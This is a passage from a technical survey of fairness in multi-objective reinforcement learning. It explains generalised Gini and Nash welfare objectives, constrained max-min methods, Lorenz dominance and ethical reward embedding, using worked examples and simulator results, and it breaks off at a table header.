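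SELLF earned 61% less than the profit-only agent, a much larger drop than the 7% for the bisimulation method. The two figures come from different simulators and different measures of fairness, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The version of SELLF with firm rejections turns down anyone whose chance of acceptance would be below 25%, which violates the theory's requirement. It still met the target, and it earned only 48% less than the profit-only agent.

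The method's effectiveness also depends on how much influence the decision-maker has. In a simulator of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation course, the goal was to equalise students' chances of passing. SELLF reduced the average gap to 0.12, no better than the penalty with full information, and no method reached 0.05. Students' starting points largely determined their results, and admission decisions could change those results only a little.

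## Traffic lights, endangered species and a data centre: weighting the worst-off most

A bank can try to narrow the gap between two groups of applicants, but a junction with four roads or a network with 16 computers has many gaps, so its designer needs a formula that combines everyone's returns into one score. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses a formula from welfare economics, the generalised Gini function, to train agents in three simulators.

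They adopt the three requirements from the first section: efficiency, impartiality and equity. Equity means preferring transfers from better-off to worse-off people, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle. The transfer must be smaller than the difference between the two people. Starting from (10, 2), a transfer of 3 gives (7, 5), which is better, but a transfer of 8 would only swap the two people's positions.

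### The generalised Gini function

The function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$\text{GGF}_w(v) = w_1 v_{(1)} + \dots + w_n v_{(n)}, \qquad v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}, \quad w_1 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

The weights add up to 1. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, returns of (10, 2) score 2 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 4.67, while (5, 5) scores 5. The equal outcome ranks higher, although its total is 10 instead of 12. An equal outcome with a low enough total would still rank below (10, 2), as (4.5, 4.5) does with a score of 4.5.

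An ordinary weighted sum attaches each weight to a particular person. Here the weights belong to ranks, so whoever falls to the bottom gets the largest one. Other well-known rules are limiting cases of the function, as the table shows for three people and a choice between X = (1, 10, 10), Y = (2, 2, 9) and Z = (2, 3, 3):

| Weights, starting with the worst-off | Resulting rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
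| All equal | Utilitarian: highest total | X |
| Everything on the worst-off | Max-min: highest minimum | Y or Z |
| Nearly everything on the worst-off, the rest shared equally | Max-min, with the total as tie-breaker | Y |
| Each weight vastly larger than the next | Leximin: highest minimum, then highest second-lowest return, and so on | Z |

Max-min alone fails two of the three requirements. It ranks (2, 2) and (2, 9) equally, which is inefficient, and it ignores transfers between people who are both above the minimum. Leximin fixes both faults but can require huge sacrifices to help the worst-off. For example, it ranks an outcome where everybody gets 1 above one where a single person gets 0 and everybody else gets 100.

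### Why the best action can depend on the starting point

With a single reward, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but under the Gini function a randomised policy can do better than any fixed one. For example, at weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the dispatcher scores 5 by tossing a coin to choose between the two one-district plans, and 4 with the split plan.

The best action can also depend on where the agent started and what it has collected since, as it did when the goal was to maximise the smaller of two totals. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a similar example for the Gini function. An agent that reaches a state having already collected (10, 0) should choose a final reward of (0, 10) over (5, 5), but an agent that starts in that state with nothing should choose (5, 5).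 Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the end and finds one best action for each state, so it cannot get both cases right.

As before, adding the running totals to the state solves the problem. Siddique and colleagues prove that this is not strictly necessary when the function applies to average returns, because for any given starting point, some randomised policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that also uses past states and actions. The totals can still help an algorithm that picks actions by scoring future returns alone, since without them it would choose (5, 5) in the example whatever the agent had already collected.

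The starting point stops mattering if the agent runs indefinitely, can always get back to the states it needs and cares about its average reward per step. Most algorithms discount later rewards instead. Siddique and colleagues prove that the best policy under discounting loses at most the following amount of long-run Gini score:

$$\bar R\,(1-\gamma)\,\big[\rho(\sigma_1) + \rho(\sigma_2)\big], \qquad \rho(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma}{\gamma - (1-\gamma)\,\sigma}$$

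Here $\bar R$ is a bound on the size of the rewards, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how long the discounted and long-run policies take to settle into a regular pattern. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are both 10, the loss is at most 22% of $\bar R$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2% at $\gamma = 0.999$. The loss may be much smaller in practice. When Siddique and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.99999 in their traffic simulator, the scores hardly changed.

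### Training an agent on the Gini score

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses a neural network to estimate action values. Their version estimates each person's return from each action and assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest Gini score in the next state.

The algorithm makes this choice separately for each possible next state, which can lower the overall score. Suppose chance leads to one of two states with equal probability. The first offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), and the second offers (0, 10) or (4, 4). In either state (4, 4) has the higher Gini score, so the agent chooses it and scores 4. If it chose the unequal option in both states, the average would be (5, 5) and the score 5. The algorithm in effect maximises the average of the Gini scores, which can never exceed the Gini score of the averages, so it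 optimises only a lower bound on the objective.

The other two algorithms, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), adjust the policy directly. Before each update, the algorithm estimates every person's average return $J_i$, ranks the people and hands out the weights accordingly:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{GGF}_w(J) = \sum_i w_{\text{rank}(i)}\, \nabla_\theta J_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. If the returns are (10, 2), the second person's return counts twice as much as the first's in the next update. The update is the same as for an ordinary weighted sum, except that the weights change whenever the ranking of the returns changes. This method optimises the objective itself and can learn randomised policies.

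### Otters, roads and hosts

In the first simulator, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. It can introduce otters, reduce their number, enforce the ban on abalone poaching, divide its effort between the last two, or do nothing. The second simulator is a junction with eight lanes. The agent chooses which lanes get a green light, and each of the four roads has its own return. In the third, the agent divides bandwidth among 16 computers, called hosts, and loses reward when queues build up in the network.

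Siddique and colleagues compared each algorithm with its Gini version. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0.67 for returns of (10, 2) and 0 for (5, 5).

| Simulator | Runs | Effect on the average | Effect on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two species | 50 | Lower density | Lower coefficient of variation, higher minimum density |
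| Four roads | 50 | Longer waits | Lower coefficient of variation |
| 16 hosts | 20 | Less bandwidth | Lower coefficient of variation |

The Gini score improved in every comparison. In the traffic simulator, PPO trained on the Gini function scored best, and waits were more even across the four roads than under ordinary PPO. Siddique and colleagues call the price of fairness there "limited" but do not give a percentage.

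Each rank's weight was half that of the next worse-off rank. With two species, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, as in the worked example. With 16 hosts, the worst-off host gets half of the total weight, while the eight best-off share 0.4%. The rule therefore comes much closer to ignoring the better-off when there are many users, and a designer who wants to avoid that has to choose weights that decrease more gradually.

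A low coefficient of variation is weak evidence of a good policy, because everyone can be equally badly off. When Siddique, Li and Cao tested several algorithms on a task of gathering gold, gems and stones, two of them had low variation but collected little and had low Gini scores. The fairest algorithm by Gini score had a higher coefficient of variation because it collected more in total.

Fairness also depends on what the returns measure. Each road's return is minus the total waiting time of all its cars. Suppose the cars on a busy road wait 300 seconds in total, and so do the cars on a quiet road. The two roads have equal returns, but if the busy road has 30 cars and the quiet one has 10, drivers wait an average of 10 seconds on the busy road and 30 on the quiet one. A city that wants to be fair to individual drivers would need a different reward.

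Averaging over episodes is questionable for the two species. If otters thrived and abalone died out in half of the episodes, and the reverse happened in the other half, the average densities could look balanced. The ecological model behind the simulator originally used a stricter reward, the lower of the two species' scores at each step. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that a designer must apply the Gini function to expected returns to guarantee fair treatment. That is reasonable for bandwidth, where a good hour can make up for a bad one, but a good episode can't make up for one in which a species dies out.

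### Units and the speed of learning

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) criticize the Gini function because its ranking of two policies can change when one person's returns are measured in different units. They argue that a fair ranking should depend only on the ratio between each person's returns under the two policies. With weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, the Gini function ranks (5, 5) above (10, 2). Measuring the first person's returns in units a tenth the size multiplies them by ten, and the function then ranks (100, 2) above (50, 5), by 34.67 to 20. Nash welfare doesn't have this problem. In the species simulator, two formulas convert otter numbers and abalone densities to a common scale, so the choice of formulas largely determines what counts as balance.

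Mandal and Gan also ask how quickly an agent can learn a fair policy when it doesn't know how its actions affect the environment. They measure regret, the total welfare lost over $T$ episodes compared with always using the best fair policy. In an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, their algorithm's regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H^2 S \sqrt{AT}\big)$$

for both max-min and the Gini function. (The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) The average loss per episode therefore halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

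The number of people does not appear in the bound. Because the weights add up to 1, a modelling error that changes everyone's return by at most 1 changes the Gini score by at most 1. For Nash welfare, by contrast, regret grows exponentially with the number of people.

The bound is still loose. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, reducing the average loss to 10% of the highest possible welfare takes up to 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mandal and Gan's lower bound for any algorithm, $\Omega(\sqrt{HSAT})$, gives only 800 episodes. Computation is a more serious obstacle. At each stage, the algorithm searches for the best policy under the most favourable model that fits the data. For the Gini function, this problem has one constraint for every possible ranking of those affected, which means about 21 trillion constraints for 16 hosts. For max-min, the time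 needed grows only polynomially.

The max-min bound improves by a factor of $H$ if people care about their total return over all episodes instead of the worst-off person's return in each episode. An agent can then favour one person in one episode and compensate another in a later one.

### Max-min with a limit that must hold

None of these objectives lets the designer set a firm limit on something else, such as a junction's emissions. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, combine the two:

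$$\max_\pi \; \min_{k} J_k(\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{K+l}(\pi) \ge C_l$$

$J_1$ to $J_K$ are the returns to compare. The remaining returns, such as emissions with a minus sign, must stay above their limits $C_l$. The term $\mathcal{H}$ is a small bonus for randomness.

Training gives each person's reward a weight $w_k$ and each limit a Lagrange multiplier $u_l$. The weights $w_k$ always add up to 1. Each time the agent learns the best policy for the resulting weighted sum, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers in the usual way and shifts weight towards the people with the lowest returns.

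The randomness bonus deals with a problem from the dispatcher's contract, where the agent swung between two extreme plans. With the bonus, nearly equal actions get nearly equal probabilities, so a small change in the weights changes the policy only a little. A single randomised policy can then meet the limit on average. The bonus lowers the worst-off return by at most $\beta \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Park and colleagues prove that the weights approach their optimal values at a geometric rate, up to an error that depends on how precisely the agent solves each weighted problem. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and requires that some policy satisfies every limit by a margin.

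On small random problems with a known optimum, the average error was 0.004. Leaving out the limits raised it to 0.325, and maximising the average instead of the minimum raised it to 0.657. Park and colleagues then used neural networks for larger problems, including a junction with 16 lanes and a limit on carbon dioxide. The table shows averages over five runs, and a lane's return is minus its total waiting time:

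| Controller | Emissions (limit 70,000) | Return of the worst lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82,698 | −27,523 |
| Best average, no limit | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Best average, with limit | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min, no limit (ARAM) | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Max-min, with limit | 69,147 | −25,229 |

Among the controllers that met the emissions limit, the max-min one cut the worst lane's waiting time by 9%. But that lane still waited 28% longer than under ARAM, an earlier max-min method that ignores emissions. With the limit in place, the controller that maximised the average left its worst lane slightly worse off than random signals did. Without the limit, maximising the average served the worst lane nearly as well as ARAM and better than a second max-min method. A max-min objective therefore does not guarantee the best result for the worst-off when neural networks approximate the solution.

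In a simulated office building, the method kept power use at 178.7, under the limit of 180. The least comfortable group of floors scored 3% higher than under a controller that maximised average comfort within the same limit. That advantage shrank to 1% when Park and colleagues froze the weights on the floors, and power use rose to 200.7 when they froze the multiplier. In a third test, a walking robot had to move quickly in two directions on limited energy. It used only 28.3 of the 50 units allowed, so the method may have missed a faster policy within the limit.

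### People with unequal claims

All of these methods assume that everybody has the same claim, but a data centre may sell faster service to some customers, and a city may want to give priority to the road that carries the morning rush. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Preferential Treatment* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) therefore also gives each person an importance weight, so that an important person is counted several times.

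Suppose three users have returns of (10, 5, 15), and the rank weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The ordinary Gini score is 8.33. If the first user is four times as important as each of the others, the function treats the users as six people with returns of 5, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 15. The lowest third of these six shares a weight of 1/2, the middle third 1/3 and the top third 1/6. The score is then

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 5 + \big(\tfrac14 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12}\big) \cdot 10 + \tfrac1{12} \cdot 15 = 9.17$$

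The second and third users are equally important, so swapping their returns leaves the score unchanged. Moving return from the better-off of the two to the worse-off raises the score. The three requirements therefore still hold among equally important users. The method gives no guidance on who deserves priority, so the designer has to decide that beforehand.

*Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, the workshop version of the paper, reports tests in the same three simulators, with ten runs each. In the data centre, one host had an importance of 1/4 and the other 15 had 1/20 each. Bandwidth varied less among those 15 hosts than it did under the standard algorithms, so hosts of equal importance still got similar bandwidth.

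Weighting worked less well at the junction. Giving more importance to the northern road shortened waits on both the northern and southern roads, because they get green lights together. Drivers from the south therefore waited less than drivers from the east and west, although all three roads had the same importance.

In the species simulator, abalone naturally reach much higher densities than otters. Raising the otters' importance weight from 0.1 to 0.9 brought the two densities closer together, and at 0.9 one of the algorithms nearly balanced them. Unequal weights can thus offset an advantage that comes from the environment or from the units in which the designer measures each return.

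Yu, Siddique and Weng also gave DQN a record of accumulated rewards and let it randomise its actions. Both changes generally raised the species' Gini-type score. The new versions also beat ordinary DQN on average density, even though ordinary DQN maximises that average. The agent cannot fully observe the populations, and past rewards reveal something about them, so part of the improvement came from better information rather than a fairer objective.

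## Deliveries, taxis and metro lines: fairness in accumulated totals

Suppose a logistics company trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible. Deliveries increase, but customers in some districts complain that service has become much worse. The agent earns more reward where addresses are close together, and because its policy depends only on the current state, it favours the same districts day after day. Engineers raise the reward for deliveries to the neglected districts, and the agent starts to neglect others.

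Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show how adjusting weights can fail. They propose that the agent maximise the Nash welfare of the totals that the districts accumulate over an episode. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

$$\text{NSW}(v) = (v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n)^{1/n}$$

If two districts receive 16 and 4 deliveries, the score is $\sqrt{64} = 8$. If they receive 9 each, it is 9, and if they receive 12 and 7, it is about 9.2, so a moderately unequal outcome can score higher than an equal one if its total is higher. Doubling one district's deliveries exactly offsets halving another's.

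If any district receives nothing, the Nash welfare is zero, so (100, 0) scores no better than (0, 0). The formula also doesn't work for negative returns, such as minus the waiting time at a junction. In training, Fan and colleagues therefore maximise the sum of $\ln(v_i + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant, and consider only policies whose totals are never negative. This is not quite the same objective when outcomes are random, although they call it equivalent. For example, a policy whose Nash welfare is 1 or 9 with equal probability has a higher average than one that always scores 4, but a lower average logarithm.

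### Why the best policy is hard to find

Fan and colleagues want each episode to be fair, so they measure welfare within each episode and maximise its expected value. They prove that this is computationally intractable because it includes an older problem as a special case, that of dividing indivisible items among people. In this case, the agent assigns one item to a person at each step, and each person's return is the value of the items they receive. The best policy therefore produces the best division. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain constant factor of the best division unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

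The problem becomes much easier if the agent applies Nash welfare to average returns. Suppose three parcels are worth 5, 4 and 3 to either of two people. The best division gives one person 5 and the other 7, for a score of 5.92. If only averages count, the agent can toss a coin for each parcel. Each person then gets 6 on average, for a score of 6. Randomising has the same effect on the averages as splitting the parcels, and efficient algorithms exist for this version of the problem.

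### Remembering who has received what

As in the earlier examples, the agent needs the running totals, and the loss from ignoring them can grow with the number of districts. Suppose a random one of ten districts receives a delivery. The agent then picks one of ten routes, each of which serves every district except one. If it remembers which district received the first delivery, it can skip that district, and all ten end with one delivery each. A policy without memory skips the right district one time in ten, and otherwise some district ends with nothing. Its expected Nash welfare is 0.1, compared with 1 for the agent that remembers.

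Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, stores a vector $Q(s,a)$ of estimated future returns for each state and action, with one entry per district. It also keeps the running totals $R$ for the current episode. After $t$ steps, apart from occasional random exploration, it picks the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(R + \gamma^t Q(s,a')\big)$$

Suppose the running totals are (6, 1), one route would add (4, 1), another would add (1, 3), and discounting is negligible. The first route is better on future returns alone, with a Nash welfare of 2 against 1.7. But the new totals would be (10, 2) for the first route and (7, 4) for the second, which score 4.5 and 5.3, so the agent takes the second.

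When the algorithm updates its table, it ignores the running totals and assumes that the next action will be the one with the best future returns. This keeps the table small, but the estimates describe an agent without memory, and the resulting behaviour is not guaranteed to be optimal.

Fan and colleagues also state that the estimates always converge, but their proof has a gap. It requires any two tables of estimates to move closer together with each update, which can fail when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose one table values the two actions available next at (4, 1) and (1, 4.01), and another values them at (4.01, 1) and (1, 4). No entry differs by more than 0.01. But the algorithm selects the second action when using the first table and the first action when using the second, so after an update at $\gamma = 0.9$ the tables differ by 2.7.

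They tested the algorithm in two grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time on several routes, and each route counts as a user. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both. In the taxi world, ignoring the running totals when choosing actions lowered Nash welfare, even when the table of estimates was the same.

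Linear weighting had the lowest Nash welfare in the taxi world, although Fan and colleagues searched for the best weights. No weights led the taxi to serve every route. Linear weighting completed the most trips overall because it kept to short ones, and Welfare Q-learning completed the second most. A simpler method, which trained one policy per route and switched between them every 227 steps, did nearly as well as Welfare Q-learning. The simpler method did worse at gathering resources, where an agent looking only for gold passes by nearby gems.

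The engineers' problem also appeared in the gathering test. With equal rewards, the linear agent tended to neglect swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, the linear agent collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mix both times, because multiplying one return by a constant does not change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

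Three of the same researchers later found a method that provably comes close to the best policy. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the best policy needs to know only the current state, the running totals and the number of steps left. Without discounting, the value of a situation is

$$V(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, R + r(s,a),\, t-1\big), \qquad V(s,R,0) = W(R)$$

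where $t$ is the number of steps left. Their algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), starts at the end of the episode, where the value is just the welfare of the totals, and works backwards. Since the totals can take too many values to list, it rounds them down to multiples of a step size $\alpha$. With $d$ goals and $T$ steps, the running time is of the order of

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d$$

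The time grows exponentially only with the number of goals. This is consistent with the earlier hardness result, in which the number of users can grow too.

The guarantee is expensive all the same. For the welfare function $\sum_i \ln(x_i + 1)$, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum multiplies $|S|^2|A|$ by about $(T^2d^2/\epsilon)^d$. With 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that factor is $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ for two goals and about $10^{32}$ for five. Peng and colleagues used a much coarser step size in their tests, $\alpha = 1$, so the guarantee doesn't cover the results. The table shows average Nash welfare in the taxi world over ten runs of 100 steps:

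| Routes | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Switching between one-route policies | Equal linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI has an advantage over Welfare Q-learning here because it starts with a complete model of the environment. (An extended version also learns the model, using the approach of E³.) But RAVI scored lower than switching, 3.0 against 4.1, when the aim was to maximise the return of the worse-served of two routes. An exact algorithm could not score lower than another policy on its own objective, so the coarse rounding probably caused the shortfall.

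*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) points out that if past rewards are remembered in full, the number of states grows without limit as episodes get longer. It proposes giving older rewards less weight. If each reward is at most 1 and the remembered total shrinks by 10% per step, the total can never exceed 10.

Equal totals at the end of a long episode can hide gaps in service, as with the dispatcher's hot meals. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that designers often need to assess fairness during the process as well as at the end. They define versions of fairness that must hold at every moment or at regular intervals.

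### Fair episodes or fair averages

Researchers disagree about whether each episode should be fair in itself. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) argues that Fan and colleagues' objective cannot ensure fairness and that an agent must maximise the welfare of expected returns. *FairDICE* (2025) also maximises the welfare of expected returns, with Nash welfare as one case. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices among fixed options, agrees with Fan and colleagues that what counts is the welfare of the sequence that actually occurs.

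The dispatcher from the first section provides a test of both claims. Suppose there is also a plan that makes nine deliveries in one district and two in the other. The table gives the Nash welfare of four policies:

| Policy | Judged per day | Judged on average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | 5 |
| (4, 4) every day | 4 | 4 |
| (9, 2) every day | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Coin toss between (9, 2) and (2, 9) | 4.24 | 5.5 |

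The first two rows repeat the earlier comparison between the coin toss and the split plan. Fan and colleagues defend their objective with a similar example. Maximising the welfare of expected returns favours the coin toss, so it does not ensure fair treatment within a day.

Judging per day has a different weakness, because it ranks (9, 2) every day level with the second coin toss, even though (9, 2) every day leaves the same district worse off all year. The average score distinguishes between the two. The generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which the August paper uses, ranks the four policies in the same order as Nash welfare under either method. Neither objective is enough to guarantee fairness, but they don't always conflict, since the second coin toss scores at least as well as any other policy on both.

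The August paper's method maximises the objective that the paper rejects. It uses the same step-by-step rewards as Kim and colleagues' method, so it maximises expected welfare per episode. The paper's Theorem 4.1 equates this with the welfare of expected returns, but the two can differ when totals vary between episodes.

The method may still be useful, because it can make an existing agent fairer without retraining it. The original policy $\pi$, which maximises total reward, stays fixed. A second, smaller network estimates how much each action will add to welfare, given the running totals, and these estimates adjust the policy's probabilities:

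$$\pi'(a \mid s,R) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\; e^{\lambda Q(s,R,a)}$$

Suppose the original policy serves district two with probability 10% and district one otherwise. If the second network scores district two higher by 2 points, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises that probability to 45%.

The table shows results for PPO agents in two simulators. In the first, the agent gathers three resources in a maze of four rooms, and in the second it harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds.

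| Agent | Maze: total | Maze: worst-off resource | Harvest: total | Harvest: worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Original with adjusted probabilities | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 280 | 57 | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total in both simulators but left the worst-off return close to zero. Training on the Gini function raised the worst-off return far more, but reduced the total by 3% in the maze and 31% in the harvest. In the harvest, this training worked only with PPO, and two other algorithms left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. The adjustment may achieve little because it cannot introduce actions that the original policy never takes. It worked better in the simulator with otters and abalone, where the adjusted agents had the highest minimum populations of all.

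### A choice of fair metro lines

City officials who are planning a metro line may want to compare several fair plans before they decide how to trade off the interests of different groups. Showing them every Pareto-optimal plan is impractical, because the number of such plans can grow exponentially. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, narrow the choice with a stricter criterion from the study of income inequality. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up cumulatively:

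$$L(v) = \big(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\; \dots,\; v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(n)}\big)$$

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector $L(v)$ Pareto-dominates the other's. Neither (8, 0) nor (5, 3) Pareto-dominates the other, but their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 8), so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0). A policy that Lorenz-dominates another has a higher generalised Gini score for every permitted set of weights, so officials can rule out the dominated policy without agreeing on weights.

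An adjustable version compares the vectors

$$\lambda\,\sigma(v) + (1-\lambda)\,L(v)$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the sorted list of returns and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is Lorenz dominance. At $\lambda = 1$ it only ignores who gets which return, so (4, 2) eliminates (1, 3). For values in between, consider (6, 3) and (8, 0). Their vectors are $(3,\, 9-3\lambda)$ and $(0,\, 8)$, so (6, 3) eliminates (8, 0) if $\lambda$ is at most 1/3. A planner who sets $\lambda$ higher gets to see both.

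Even the strictest setting can leave very unequal plans in the set. For example, the plans (8, 0) and (3, 4) have Lorenz vectors (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other, and both stay in the set.

Michailidis and colleagues applied the criterion to simulations of Amsterdam and Xi'an, China. The agent draws a metro line across a grid of the city one cell at a time, taking 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. The simulations sort the cells into between two and ten groups by average house price, and each group's return is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. The simulator is deterministic, so a line's returns in a single episode equal its average returns.

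A single neural network, the Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN), learns the whole set of policies. Its inputs are the current cell, the desired return for each group and the desired number of remaining steps, and its output is a probability for each direction. The network learns by imitating the best lines found so far. To find better ones, the algorithm takes a good line, sets the desired returns slightly above what that line achieved, and stores the line the network then generates. When its memory is full, the algorithm discards lines that are far from the Lorenz-optimal ones or too similar to others.

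The main comparison was with the Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), an earlier method that works the same way but keeps lines close to the Pareto-optimal ones. With ten groups in Xi'an, PCN produced more than 60 policies and LCN fewer than ten. LCN also had higher Sen welfare (total return times one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality) for every number of groups.

This was expected, since LCN searches for equal outcomes. More surprisingly, it also overtook PCN on two measures that do not reward fairness. With more than four groups, its policies had a larger hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible returns they cover. With more than six, they also did better across a range of linear preferences. PCN's hypervolume collapsed beyond seven groups, probably because it had too many different lines to imitate. A third method, based on linear weights, did much worse than either,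 but it was trained for only 30,000 steps, compared with over 200,000 in its original tests on large problems.

Michailidis and colleagues show two metro lines that start from the same cell, one for each extreme of $\lambda$. On a common scale, the fairer line gives three groups (52, 61, 47) and the other gives them (33, 63, 50). The other line is not Pareto-dominated, because it serves two of the groups slightly better, but the fairer line eliminates it unless $\lambda$ is above 0.875.

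The researchers also tried measuring every line's distance from a single target, to keep plans like (8, 0) from guiding training. One target divides the highest total found so far equally among the groups, which turns (8, 0) into (4, 4). This target served a range of preferences better with more than five groups, but with more than six it produced almost as many policies as PCN. The other target, the average of the Lorenz-optimal returns, kept the set below ten policies and did well on Sen welfare throughout.

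### Changing the weights after training

In June 2026, Siddique and colleagues proposed another way to offer a set of fair policies. Their network takes the Gini weights as an input, so users can change them after training. The simplest version has no memory, the second adds running totals to the state, and the third also randomises its actions.

They prove that policies with memory can do at least as well as policies without it, and likewise for randomisation, but not that either does strictly better. They also state that some linear weighting always selects a policy with the highest Gini score, which is true only if the selected policies include mixtures. With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the dispatcher's split plan scores 4 and each one-district plan scores 3.3, yet no linear weighting selects the split plan.

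In tests on the two species, on resource gathering and on advertising for seven products, the new methods had higher Gini scores than PCN and two methods based on linear weights. The tests did not include LCN. In resource gathering, memory raised the hypervolume from 16.9 to 20.4, and randomisation raised it further to 24.4. In advertising, the three versions scored between 10.5 and 10.6, with a spread of about 2.4 between runs, so these results are no reason to prefer one over another. Because the weights apply to ranks, a shop can decide how much to favour whichever product is doing worst, but it cannot give priority to a particular product.

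## Designing an environment in which the ethical policy earns most

Nash welfare and the Gini function let a large enough gain for one person offset a loss to another. Some moral limits should not allow such trades. For example, a robot sent to buy medicine should never steal it, no matter how long the queue is. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) works out how large a moral reward must be for an agent that only maximises its total reward to respect such limits.

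The designer starts with an individual reward $R_0$ for performing the agent's task and an ethical reward in two parts. The normative part $R_N$ is a penalty for breaking a moral requirement and is never positive. The evaluative part $R_E$ is a bonus for praiseworthy acts and is never negative. The corresponding returns are $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$. A policy is ethical if it maximizes both $V_N$ and $V_E$. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher $V_0$.

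Ethical embedding is the search for a weight $w$ such that every policy that maximises the return on

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal. The agent then trains on a single reward and needs no special algorithm.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists. Write $V_e$ for $V_N + V_E$, and compare an ethical-optimal policy $\pi^*$ with an unethical one, $\rho$. The unethical policy may earn more individual reward, but its ethical return is lower, so $\pi^*$ scores higher as soon as

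$$w > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{\pi^*}}{V_e^{\pi^*} - V_e^{\rho}}$$

A finite environment has finitely many policies that take one fixed action in each state, so one of them has the largest ratio. Any positive weight above that ratio is enough.

An ethical-optimal policy maximises the ethical return outright, so it does not matter here that linear weighting cannot select a compromise like the dispatcher's split plan. The method amounts to a constrained design that requires the best ethical return available, with a Lagrange multiplier that the designer calculates before training. Whether violations are judged on average or per episode also matters less than usual. If some policy can avoid every violation, the highest possible $V_N$ is zero, and since penalties are never positive, an average of zero means that no episode contains a violation.

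### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method in a small grid world. Two agents are heading to different destinations, and rubbish blocks the left agent's path. That agent can throw the rubbish at the other agent, move it aside without hitting anyone, or push it to a bin. The agent earns 20 for being at its destination and loses 1 on every other step. Hitting the other agent subtracts 10 from its normative reward, and using the bin adds 10 to its evaluative reward.

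The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are best for some value of $w$. An extended form of value iteration, a standard planning method, can do this for all weights at once.
2. Pick the policy with the highest ethical return.
3. Calculate the weight above which that policy beats all the others.

In the civility game, the first step leaves three policies:

| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Score at weight $w$ | Best when $w$ is |
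|---|---|---|---|---|---|
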